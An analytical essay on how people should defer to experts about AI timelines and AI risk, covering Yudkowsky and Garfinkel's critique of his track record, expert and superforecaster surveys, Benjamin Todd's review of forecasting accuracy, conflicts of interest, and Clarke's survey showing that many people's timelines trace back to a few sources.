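Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues that an institution run by clever people can still get something badly wrong when nobody who could correct the mistake would gain from doing so. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was much too tight. An amateur should rarely expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who finds a mispriced share can make money from it, whereas there was no similar reward for being right about Japanese monetary policy.

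The usual reply is that every crank believes the experts are wrong and that he is the exception. Yudkowsky answers with an example about dreaming. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If your only evidence were that you think you are awake, you should be about 67% sure that you are. But you have much more specific evidence, and you may use it even though a dreamer would claim to have it too. He thinks that, likewise, someone who has practised good reasoning and seen it work shouldn't judge their own reliability by the average of everyone who thinks they reason well.

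In the comments on his essay, Lewis answers a defender who had said that Yudkowsky and his circle have a very strong record. He reduces Yudkowsky's position to the claims that expert groups are fairly often so bad at finding the truth that a careful outsider would do better, and that outsiders can reliably identify those cases. He thinks a good record of such cases would be the best evidence for both claims, and he doesn't see one. He says Yudkowsky got the argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority. The book's other success was a medical treatment that worked for one person, and it also reports a large bet on nutrition that Yudkowsky lost. The researcher Carl Shulman took a position in between, crediting Yudkowsky with some striking successes but saying he tends to overestimate how dysfunctional institutions are.

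Yudkowsky himself warns about this in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, where he says that sloppy critics will find a broken institution whenever they look for one, whether or not one exists.

Lewis did credit the rationalist community with one big win, on AI. For a reader choosing whom to believe about AI, that matters more than a lost bet about nutrition. But it isn't decisive, because someone can see early that a technology will be important without knowing when it will arrive or how hard it will be to control. Critics of modesty have a better case for distrusting the old consensus that AI risk was a fringe concern than for trusting any particular arrival date.

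### Whether people can tell who the experts are

Lewis debated deference with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at an effective altruism conference in 2018. Habryka agreed with much of the theory but thought it would go wrong in practice. Theologians have thought about God more than anyone else and mostly believe in him, yet few people in the audience would have deferred to them. Lewis admitted that people choosing which experts to defer to have plenty of room to get the answer they want, by giving one group slightly more weight than another.

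His essay gives an example closer to AI. In the early 1940s, someone who wanted to know whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible could have asked explosives experts, who would probably have said no, or the physicists on the Manhattan Project, who would have said yes. To pick the right group, the person would have needed to know that the question was about physics. Someone asking about transformative AI has to choose among machine learning researchers, company staff, economists and superforecasters, which already requires an opinion about what kind of question it is.

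The premise that experts can be identified therefore conflicts with the premise that studying the subject is too demanding. The less people know, the more they need an expert and the harder it is for them to choose one. According to *Knowing Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that amateurs can fairly easily find evidence that they are bad at judging which of two expert camps is more reliable, which makes the problem worse.

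People also disagree about whether someone may stop trusting an expert because of the expert's answer to the question in dispute. One commenter told Lewis that this is sometimes obviously right. If an apparently intelligent person denies that it is wrong to torture people for fun, their answer is evidence of bad judgement. The commenter wanted to treat AI researchers who dismissed AI risk with weak arguments in the same way. Lewis replied that people who do this can never discover that they are wrong. A crank who has convinced himself that mathematicians are mistaken about infinite numbers can conclude from their disagreement that they are all fools. Lewis was willing to move his own view towards that of the more sceptical AI researchers even if their arguments seemed weak.

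Lewis's rule protects people from stubbornness, but following it means ignoring some of the best evidence they have, because an expert's argument on the question often reveals more than their job title does. It seems more workable to follow Shulman's suggestion and look at the details far enough to see what kind of reasoning each side uses, then ask how well that kind of reasoning has worked elsewhere. This takes effort, so deferring well saves less work than it first appears to.

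### Accuracy for one person and accuracy for the group

Even if every premise so far is true, the belief that is most accurate for one person may be worse for everyone who relies on that person. To see how, suppose the ten forecasters in the earlier example now speak in turn, and each publishes the average of their own impression and all earlier impressions. The second speaker's figure is typically 7.1 years out instead of 10, and the tenth's 3.2. Across the group, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 10 years to 5.4.

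But the average of the ten published figures gets worse. Its typical error rises from 3.2 years to 4.1, because the first speaker's impression now makes up 29% of the average and the last speaker's only 1%. A reader who knew the speaking order could avoid this increase by using only the last figure, but readers of AI forecasts seldom know who had listened to whom.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same pattern among real forecasters on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs predict companies' quarterly earnings. Users who looked at other people's predictions gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate.

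Users who looked at other people's forecasts might have had less information of their own, so Da and Huang ran an experiment. They hid the forecasts from randomly chosen users, collected a blind prediction from each, and then let them look and revise it. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind predictions was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks and less accurate for two, with one tie. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015, and its average forecast became more accurate over the following year.

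Even when users could see each other's estimates, their average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time, according to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), so the experiment doesn't imply that people should ignore a crowd whose members have influenced one another. Earnings forecasters also find out every quarter how accurate they were, and some of them have useful private information, such as what they see as a company's customers or employees. Most people who publish AI timelines have less private information to lose. Da and Huang found that the most influential users were no more accurate than others, yet people followed them, and their early mistakes stayed in the final average. This is probably the finding that carries over best to AI timelines.

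Individuals have little reason to prevent this. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each guess mixes the crowd's average so far with the person's own observation:

guess = D × (crowd average) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

As D rises, the crowd takes longer to find the true weight, because each person adds less new information. But if the others' D is below about 78%, each person's most accurate guess is a copy of the average. The commenter compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. The threshold comes from an unpublished model and depends on its assumptions, but the incentive to copy doesn't depend on the exact number.

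Lewis accepts that a community would stop learning if everybody deferred. He proposes that people report their independent impressions in public but act on their all-things-considered views. He cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy that economists in general favour.

However, acting privately on the consensus can still influence what others believe. Another commenter points out that when donations help an organisation grow, people take its growth as a sign of what others believe, and may then count the same opinion twice.

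How much people should defer can also depend on their role. In the comments on Joey's post, a user called Emrik suggests that people who allocate money should defer freely, because they need accurate beliefs. People searching for new ideas should look where others aren't looking, and can be useful to the community even if they are usually wrong. Forecasters need beliefs that are safe for others to copy, which may mean publishing their independent impressions. Most people have more than one of these roles. A researcher might reasonably accept a consensus timeline when deciding how much to save for retirement and ignore it when choosing which hypothesis to test.

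### What the person who defers loses

Researchers may find it hard to work for years on an idea that they think, all things considered, is probably wrong. Lewis concedes that this may be too much to ask of most people, and that good research may require some overconfidence. Da and Huang's results similarly imply that overconfident users, who rely too heavily on their own information, can improve the group's average.

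Understanding matters for practical reasons too. One reply to Joey describes deferring to 80,000 Hours when choosing a broad problem to work on, which was simple enough. But someone working within a field constantly has to choose research questions, employers and projects. On narrow topics it can be hard even to identify the experts, and nobody publishes a forecast for each decision.

A forecast taken from someone else also goes out of date, and a person with no model of their own has to wait for the forecaster to update it. Lewis answers worries about delay in general by arguing that modest people are slow to accept bad new ideas as well as good ones, and that there are more bad ones. This is a fair defence of being slow to accept fashionable theories, but it works less well for new measurements, which people can usually accept without rejecting any expert's view.

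Part of Lewis's essay offers a better answer to the problem. He suggests that people could work out for themselves which considerations bear on a question and how they fit together, while borrowing the experts' judgement of how much each one matters. Someone who did this with a timeline would know that it depended on, say, how quickly AI speeds up programming. When a new study of programmers came out, they could adjust their forecast date, even if they had borrowed all their original numbers.

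### The argument over deference culture

Joey's June 2022 post began by saying that effective altruism has a strong culture of deference, and commenters disagreed about whether it was too strong. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI timelines many people have since adopted, doubted that effective altruists defer more than law students or other groups he had belonged to. He thought they were just more likely to admit it. A reader replied that they still deferred a lot by the movement's own standards, and Kokotajlo agreed. He thought more of them should defer less, and said that deference on AI timelines in particular had frustrated him.

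The researcher Stefan Schubert took the opposite view, arguing that people naturally give too much weight to their own beliefs and that effective altruists have probably not corrected for this enough. Laboratory evidence supports the first claim. A review quoted by a commenter on Lewis's essay found 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from others, and only four in which they made too much. But the participants in such experiments don't usually share friends, funders and a web forum with the people whose opinions they are weighing, so the results may not apply as well to effective altruists.

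Joey replied to Schubert that some very valuable organisations exist only because their founders ignored experienced people's advice. One of his two examples was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury later convicted the founder of fraud. The example seemed to support ignoring advice only because nobody yet knew what would happen to FTX, and most lists of successful mavericks have the same problem.

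Schubert and Joey were also partly addressing different questions. Schubert asked how much weight people should give their own beliefs when deciding what to do, and the evidence on that question mostly favours him. Joey worried about what the whole movement would miss if few people investigated for themselves. Both can be right, and if they are, the movement needs more people to investigate and needs them to be less confident in what they find.

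TsviBT proposes a less demanding option than either. He thinks the apparent agreement that AGI will arrive within a decade is somewhat overconfident, and also less widespread than it looks, because many who repeat it have no reasons of their own. He wants them to say so and to name the person they are relying on. Critics could then examine that person's argument instead of arguing with a vague consensus that nobody in particular will defend. People could still hold the most accurate belief they can find, and others could see how few people reached it independently. This would produce no new evidence, so somebody would still have to investigate.

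## Judging whom to trust

Naming the person one defers to, as TsviBT suggests, leaves open why it should be that person. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in its hardest form, where two apparent experts contradict each other and the listener knows too little to judge the answer directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that the listener can use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives
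2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. how other experts rate them, including through degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, and he is neither hopeful nor despairing about how often such evidence will settle a dispute. AI makes all five kinds harder to use.

### Arguments, head counts and credentials

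A listener who can't check an expert's premises can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that well-coached speakers can look better informed than they are. Debates about AI are seldom even this informative, because both sides have had years to prepare their answers.

Counting heads works only if the people counted are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A hundred followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. More generally, if X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if

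P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

Suppose one forecaster's belief in AGI by 2035 raises a reader's probability from 50% to 67%, and a colleague then agrees with the forecaster. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time whether the forecaster is right or wrong, the reader should stay at 67%. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time when the forecaster is right but only 40% of the time when the forecaster is wrong, the colleague must be doing some checking, and the reader should go up to 80%.

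There is no majority view on the dangers of AI to defer to. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, but a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. As Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, people can usually trust an expert consensus, but this field doesn't have one. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% to a similar question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to who chose to attend.

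Credentials show that other experts approve of someone's work in a particular field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, because computers would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining why this didn't happen. He said that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his picture of the job on one former student, who only read scans and never talked to people. Hinton was largely right about the technology, which was his area of expertise, and regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, but he was wrong about hospitals. Most forecasts of what AI will do to the world require knowledge of both AI and the institutions that use it,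 and no credential covers both.

AI safety has few formal credentials, so newcomers rely on what established researchers think of one another. The forum post *Evaluating expertise* points out that newcomers still have to decide whether those researchers are good judges.

### Yudkowsky's record

Track records are attractive because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people could predict it now, but anyone in the city that day can look up and see whether an astronomer was right. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have a good method, even if onlookers don't know what it is.

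Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, applied this test to Eliezer Yudkowsky after Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

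Two of his six examples are predictions that clearly failed. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel gives three more examples in which he thinks Yudkowsky was far too confident. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small group in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power and producing an AI that rewrote its own code and soon took over the world. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which are attempts to infer how advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice. The sixth example is that, as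 far as Garfinkel knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Such selection is a serious weakness in a track-record test. A list of misses shows that a forecaster makes mistakes but not how often, and almost anyone who has published bold predictions for 25 years would have some. To compare Yudkowsky with other researchers, somebody would have to search their old writing just as thoroughly.

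The two clearest failures are also the oldest, but Garfinkel argues that the nanotechnology forecast is too similar to Yudkowsky's current position to ignore, because both are confident predictions of near-term extinction from an emerging technology. He also rejects the comparison to a silly school essay, since the forecast led Yudkowsky to help found an organisation.

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is only partly settled. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had stressed and Yudkowsky had played down. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Nobody yet knows whether AI will improve itself abruptly, though METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled makes the idea harder to dismiss than it was in 2022.

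After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel listed what he would change. He said he had given reasons for and against trusting Yudkowsky without showing how to weigh them, so his main conclusion lacked support. He also thought he should have explained that the examples were just the ones that came to mind after he read a lot of old material. He might also drop the coherence arguments, because commenters had suggested a more favourable reading of them.

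He still thought that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person has usually thought about it the longest, but may have become attached to it.

### Whole worldviews or single numbers

Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident but objected to Garfinkel's method. Searching for failed predictions favours people who never make bold claims, because they leave none to find. In new fields, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." The method also favours people who publish their all-things-considered views over people who publish their independent impressions. If everyone chose whom to trust this way, they would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

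Ngo would first correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give weight to his whole worldview, including his opinions about what to do, because a thinker's estimates depend on one another. If a donor accepted Yudkowsky's view that AI risk is enormous but ignored his apparent view that money can do little about it, the donor would be following a plan that Yudkowsky doesn't recommend.

To show that the exact amount of deference often matters little, Ngo imagined an organisation that is valuable only if Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks they are 90% likely and Ngo thinks they are 10% likely. If a donor defers entirely to one or the other, the organisation's expected value changes ninefold. But suppose the donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight and gives Ngo's figure the rest:

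0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

That is only about twice Ngo's own figure, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain area.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that such disagreements can change the value of an action by factors of thousands. His example was preventing pandemics that could cause human extinction. Preventing such a pandemic matters in half of possible futures if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but in only one in 10,000 if the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky.

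Ngo and Shah eventually agreed that a reasonable procedure is to choose a panel of thinkers, give each a weight, and divide resources among the policies they recommend. Shah noted that the weights would still matter, because cutting one thinker's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo wanted to set the weights by how well each thinker's past advice would have worked out, which Shah thought would be extremely hard to measure.

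This procedure suits a foundation, which can divide its money. A student choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety can't easily spend 30% of a career on each worldview, and so needs the kind of probability Garfinkel was asking about. Yudkowsky's past advice doesn't settle the matter either. His warnings about AI in the 2000s look very good now, but his plan for a small team to build superhuman AI by about 2010 does not.

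### Machine-learning researchers

Anyone unwilling to rely on a single thinker can turn to a group. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisation analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences.

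Each respondent gives either dates for three fixed probabilities or probabilities for three fixed dates. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. His reanalysis of the 2023 answers gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

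The survey's strangest result is a 56-year gap between the answers to two questions that should have nearly the same answer. One is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other is when they will be able to do so for every occupation. Both are about what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Yet in the 2024 survey, the pooled answers reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations.

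The difference of 56 years is nearly four times the gap between Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Ege Erdil's of 2045. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the respondents expect AI that is better than people at everything to go unused for several generations. The 56-year difference also puzzles the researchers who ran the survey. Perhaps respondents think of benchmarks when they are asked about "tasks" and of surgeons and judges when they are asked about "occupations". Many of them evidently have no settled date in mind, and someone who wants to defer to "AI researchers" can get a date in either half of the century by choosing the question.

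The date for tasks has also moved quickly, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Someone who adopted the 2022 date would have had to make it 12 years earlier in 2023.

Answers about catastrophe vary less with the wording. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version of the question, the median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Selection bias may affect all these figures, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

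### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 89 superforecasters with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later in mixed teams. The organisers wanted to see whether people with different backgrounds would converge if they had months to explain their reasons.

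The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts mostly didn't come to agree. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Secondhand accounts can omit this disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports only the tournament's figure of about 3%. The result also casts doubt on Goldman's first test. If months of discussion among well-informed people couldn't show which side had the better arguments, a newcomer who watches a debate is unlikely to find out.

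On the tournament's short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the experts were more accurate on AI. The table gives the chance each group had assigned to AI doing as well by 2025 as it actually did.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
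| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave two to four times as much probability to each result. The four results are closely related, because all of them depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, and three involve mathematics or examination questions. If we treat them as a single surprise, a reader who had trusted both groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. Even the lower odds apply only to forecasts of AI capabilities, and it would be a mistake to use them to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

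*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. The experts disagreed widely. Asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize), the top quarter of the experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Knowing that both groups were experts wouldn't have helped a reader choose between their forecasts.

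Wladawsky-Berger also repeats the claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected that claim after readers objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. Readers who took 23% as the experts' own probability were deferring to a belief the experts hadn't stated.

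### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked back over 18 months of AI progress and compared several of these groups. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that when they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

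| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
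| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median AI researcher in the 2024 survey: about 2054 | AI solution published in September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel but still missed badly on the first two. He explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be close to a high one.

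The ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that most of them underestimated the pace of AI progress. Nearly all the measures depend on how fast AI has progressed since 2024, so someone who expected fast progress for bad reasons would also have scored well. Company leaders mostly made public remarks, which are harder to score than a panel's answers to fixed questions.

A tally with stricter rules makes prominent forecasters look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Because the ledger covers only the loudest predictions, its score probably isn't typical. It also counts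 a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The stricter standard suits someone with a deadline next year, but Todd's is more useful to someone choosing a five-year degree.

Isolated successes are weak evidence. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's mathematical results. But so many executives make predictions that some will be right by luck. Goldman puts more weight on successes that luck can't easily explain, such as finding a sequence of steps that lands a spacecraft on the Moon.

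### From benchmarks to the rest of the century

A forecaster's good record of predicting AI benchmark results is mainly evidence that they can judge how fast AI is improving. The more a longer-range question depends on that speed, the more relevant the record is.

The recent benchmark record can change a reader's timeline for transformative AI a lot without giving any reason to prefer an optimist's estimate of the risk to a pessimist's. Suppose the record raises from 50% to 90% the reader's confidence that fast progress will continue. If the reader gives transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance with continued fast progress and a 10% chance without it, the overall chance rises from 35% to 55%. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept these figures, but the optimist puts the chance that transformative AI would cause a catastrophe at 5% and the pessimist puts it at 90%. The optimist's overall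 estimate of catastrophe rises from about 1.8% to 2.8%, and the pessimist's from about 32% to 50%. The pessimist's estimate is 18 times the optimist's both before and after.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says people in the AI industry have been right that the technology would improve very quickly, but he sees little sign so far of the economic growth, job losses or changes to daily life that many of them expected. Todd likewise counts the lack of large effects on GDP and employment among the things he and most other forecasters got right.

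Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a 2026 study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days. Even in that case, they expected the American labour force participation rate to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%. They may be right that economies change slowly, or they may have applied ordinary experience to a scenario unlike anything in it. We can't tell which from their record on ordinary economies.

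Track records are most useful when an expert repeats the same task and gets clear results. In unpredictable settings, according to *What leads experts astray?*, choosing an expert by reputation and past performance might often be no better than choosing one at random. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

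When someone has no track record, *Evaluating expertise* suggests looking at how they formed their judgement and asking whether that process would make it accurate. A METR researcher who has measured dozens of models has had plenty of practice at predicting what the next one will do, with feedback on those predictions, but it is hard to name any practice that would make someone good at estimating the chance of human extinction.

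### Interests

Conflicts of interest are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have a similar stake in forecasts about AI, because the expectation of rapid progress attracts investors and staff.

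A listener who followed this test strictly would have trusted the superforecasters over the company leaders and, by Todd's account, would have done worse. People with an interest in the answer often also have the best information.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may know more from experience: 59% of them said that AI cut a suitable task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who own shares in one have a reason to keep expecting it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

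People can correct for a source's bias if they know its size. Todd does this for company leaders when he advises treating a prediction of six months as six to 18 months. But he could work out the correction only because the dates of their short-range predictions had passed. Nobody has measured how much the same interests distort their beliefs about 2050 or human extinction.

A company gains if customers and regulators think its products are safe, but talk of world-changing power can also be good advertising. Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve some extra weight. For example, Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though Anthropic had little obvious reason to want that said.

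Safety researchers have interests of their own, though, because their funding and standing depend partly on the danger being real. Goldman warns that a whole research community competing for money may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders. Novices can rarely detect this, since most of the people competent to check the evidence belong to the same community. Superforecasters mostly come from outside that community, but they have been among the worst at predicting AI progress.

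## Who defers to whom, and how one opinion gets counted many times

In Goldman's example, a guru's opinion is no more credible for having a hundred followers who believe whatever he believes. Anyone who relies on a consensus about AI therefore needs to know how many people reached it independently. Sam Clarke raised this problem in October 2022, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. He suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves, and that everyone was treating everyone else's figures as independent impressions. He wrote that all the community's knowledge of the subject might come from about ten people.

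Clarke worried mainly that people would be overconfident in their timelines because they thought they had more evidence than they did, and that the community could come to believe it had more or less settled the question. Groups of friends might also drift towards the same date just by talking to each other. He didn't think this was always bad, since it is useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

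One of his readers had seen something similar. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When the reader asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader then talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. But the reader had probably heard something much closer to one forecast than to twelve, and the dozen people would have sounded just as sure if Hassabis had been wrong.

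### Whom people said they followed

Clarke followed up his post with a survey, which Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Each respondent named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. They could also name themselves to indicate that they relied on their independent impression.

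The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Four people came next: Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of them came up roughly twice as often as anyone further down. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall pattern stayed the same.

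Clarke then grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report formed an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was the only member of a third. The five most-named people therefore belonged to only three clusters. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often also deferred to people in those clusters, in which case the survey understated the amount of deference.

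The survey has obvious weaknesses, and Clarke lists most of them. Anyone could respond, so the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone the people who make decisions based on timelines. Respondents named those they defer to but didn't say how much weight they gave each. They also had to decide for themselves how much thinking turns a borrowed view into an independent one.

More people named themselves than Clarke had expected, possibly because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. A commenter suggested that "Who do people claim to defer to?" might be a better title for the results, since even in an anonymous survey people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no independent view. Another commenter noted that the research group Epoch AI had weighted its sources differently, giving less weight to Cotra and more to the forecasting website Metaculus and the forecasting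 group Samotsvety.

Respondents answered a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before AI 2027 came out, so the ranking can't show whom the community follows today.

Some more recent evidence is indirect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction probably won't come true. It thanks eight people for comments or discussion, including Cotra, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Buck Shlegeris. A reader who checks Redwood Research's forecast against the AI Futures Project's is therefore comparing people who had already discussed the question with each other. Still, people can comment on a draft without deferring to its author, and those who talk often can disagree.

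Software defaults can have a similar effect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explain that the project's website now starts with Kokotajlo's inputs instead of Lifland's, to reduce confusion. If a hundred visitors leave the settings alone and report the result as the model's forecast, they are all reporting Kokotajlo's opinion.

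### Counting the same evidence twice

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, use an example to show how much a shared source matters. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm tomorrow. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and your friends usually but not always pass them on correctly. Alex tells you there will be a storm, which raises your probability to 68%. Jessie then says the same. Your probability should rise to 82% if Jessie read a different report from Alex, but only to 76% if they read the same one.

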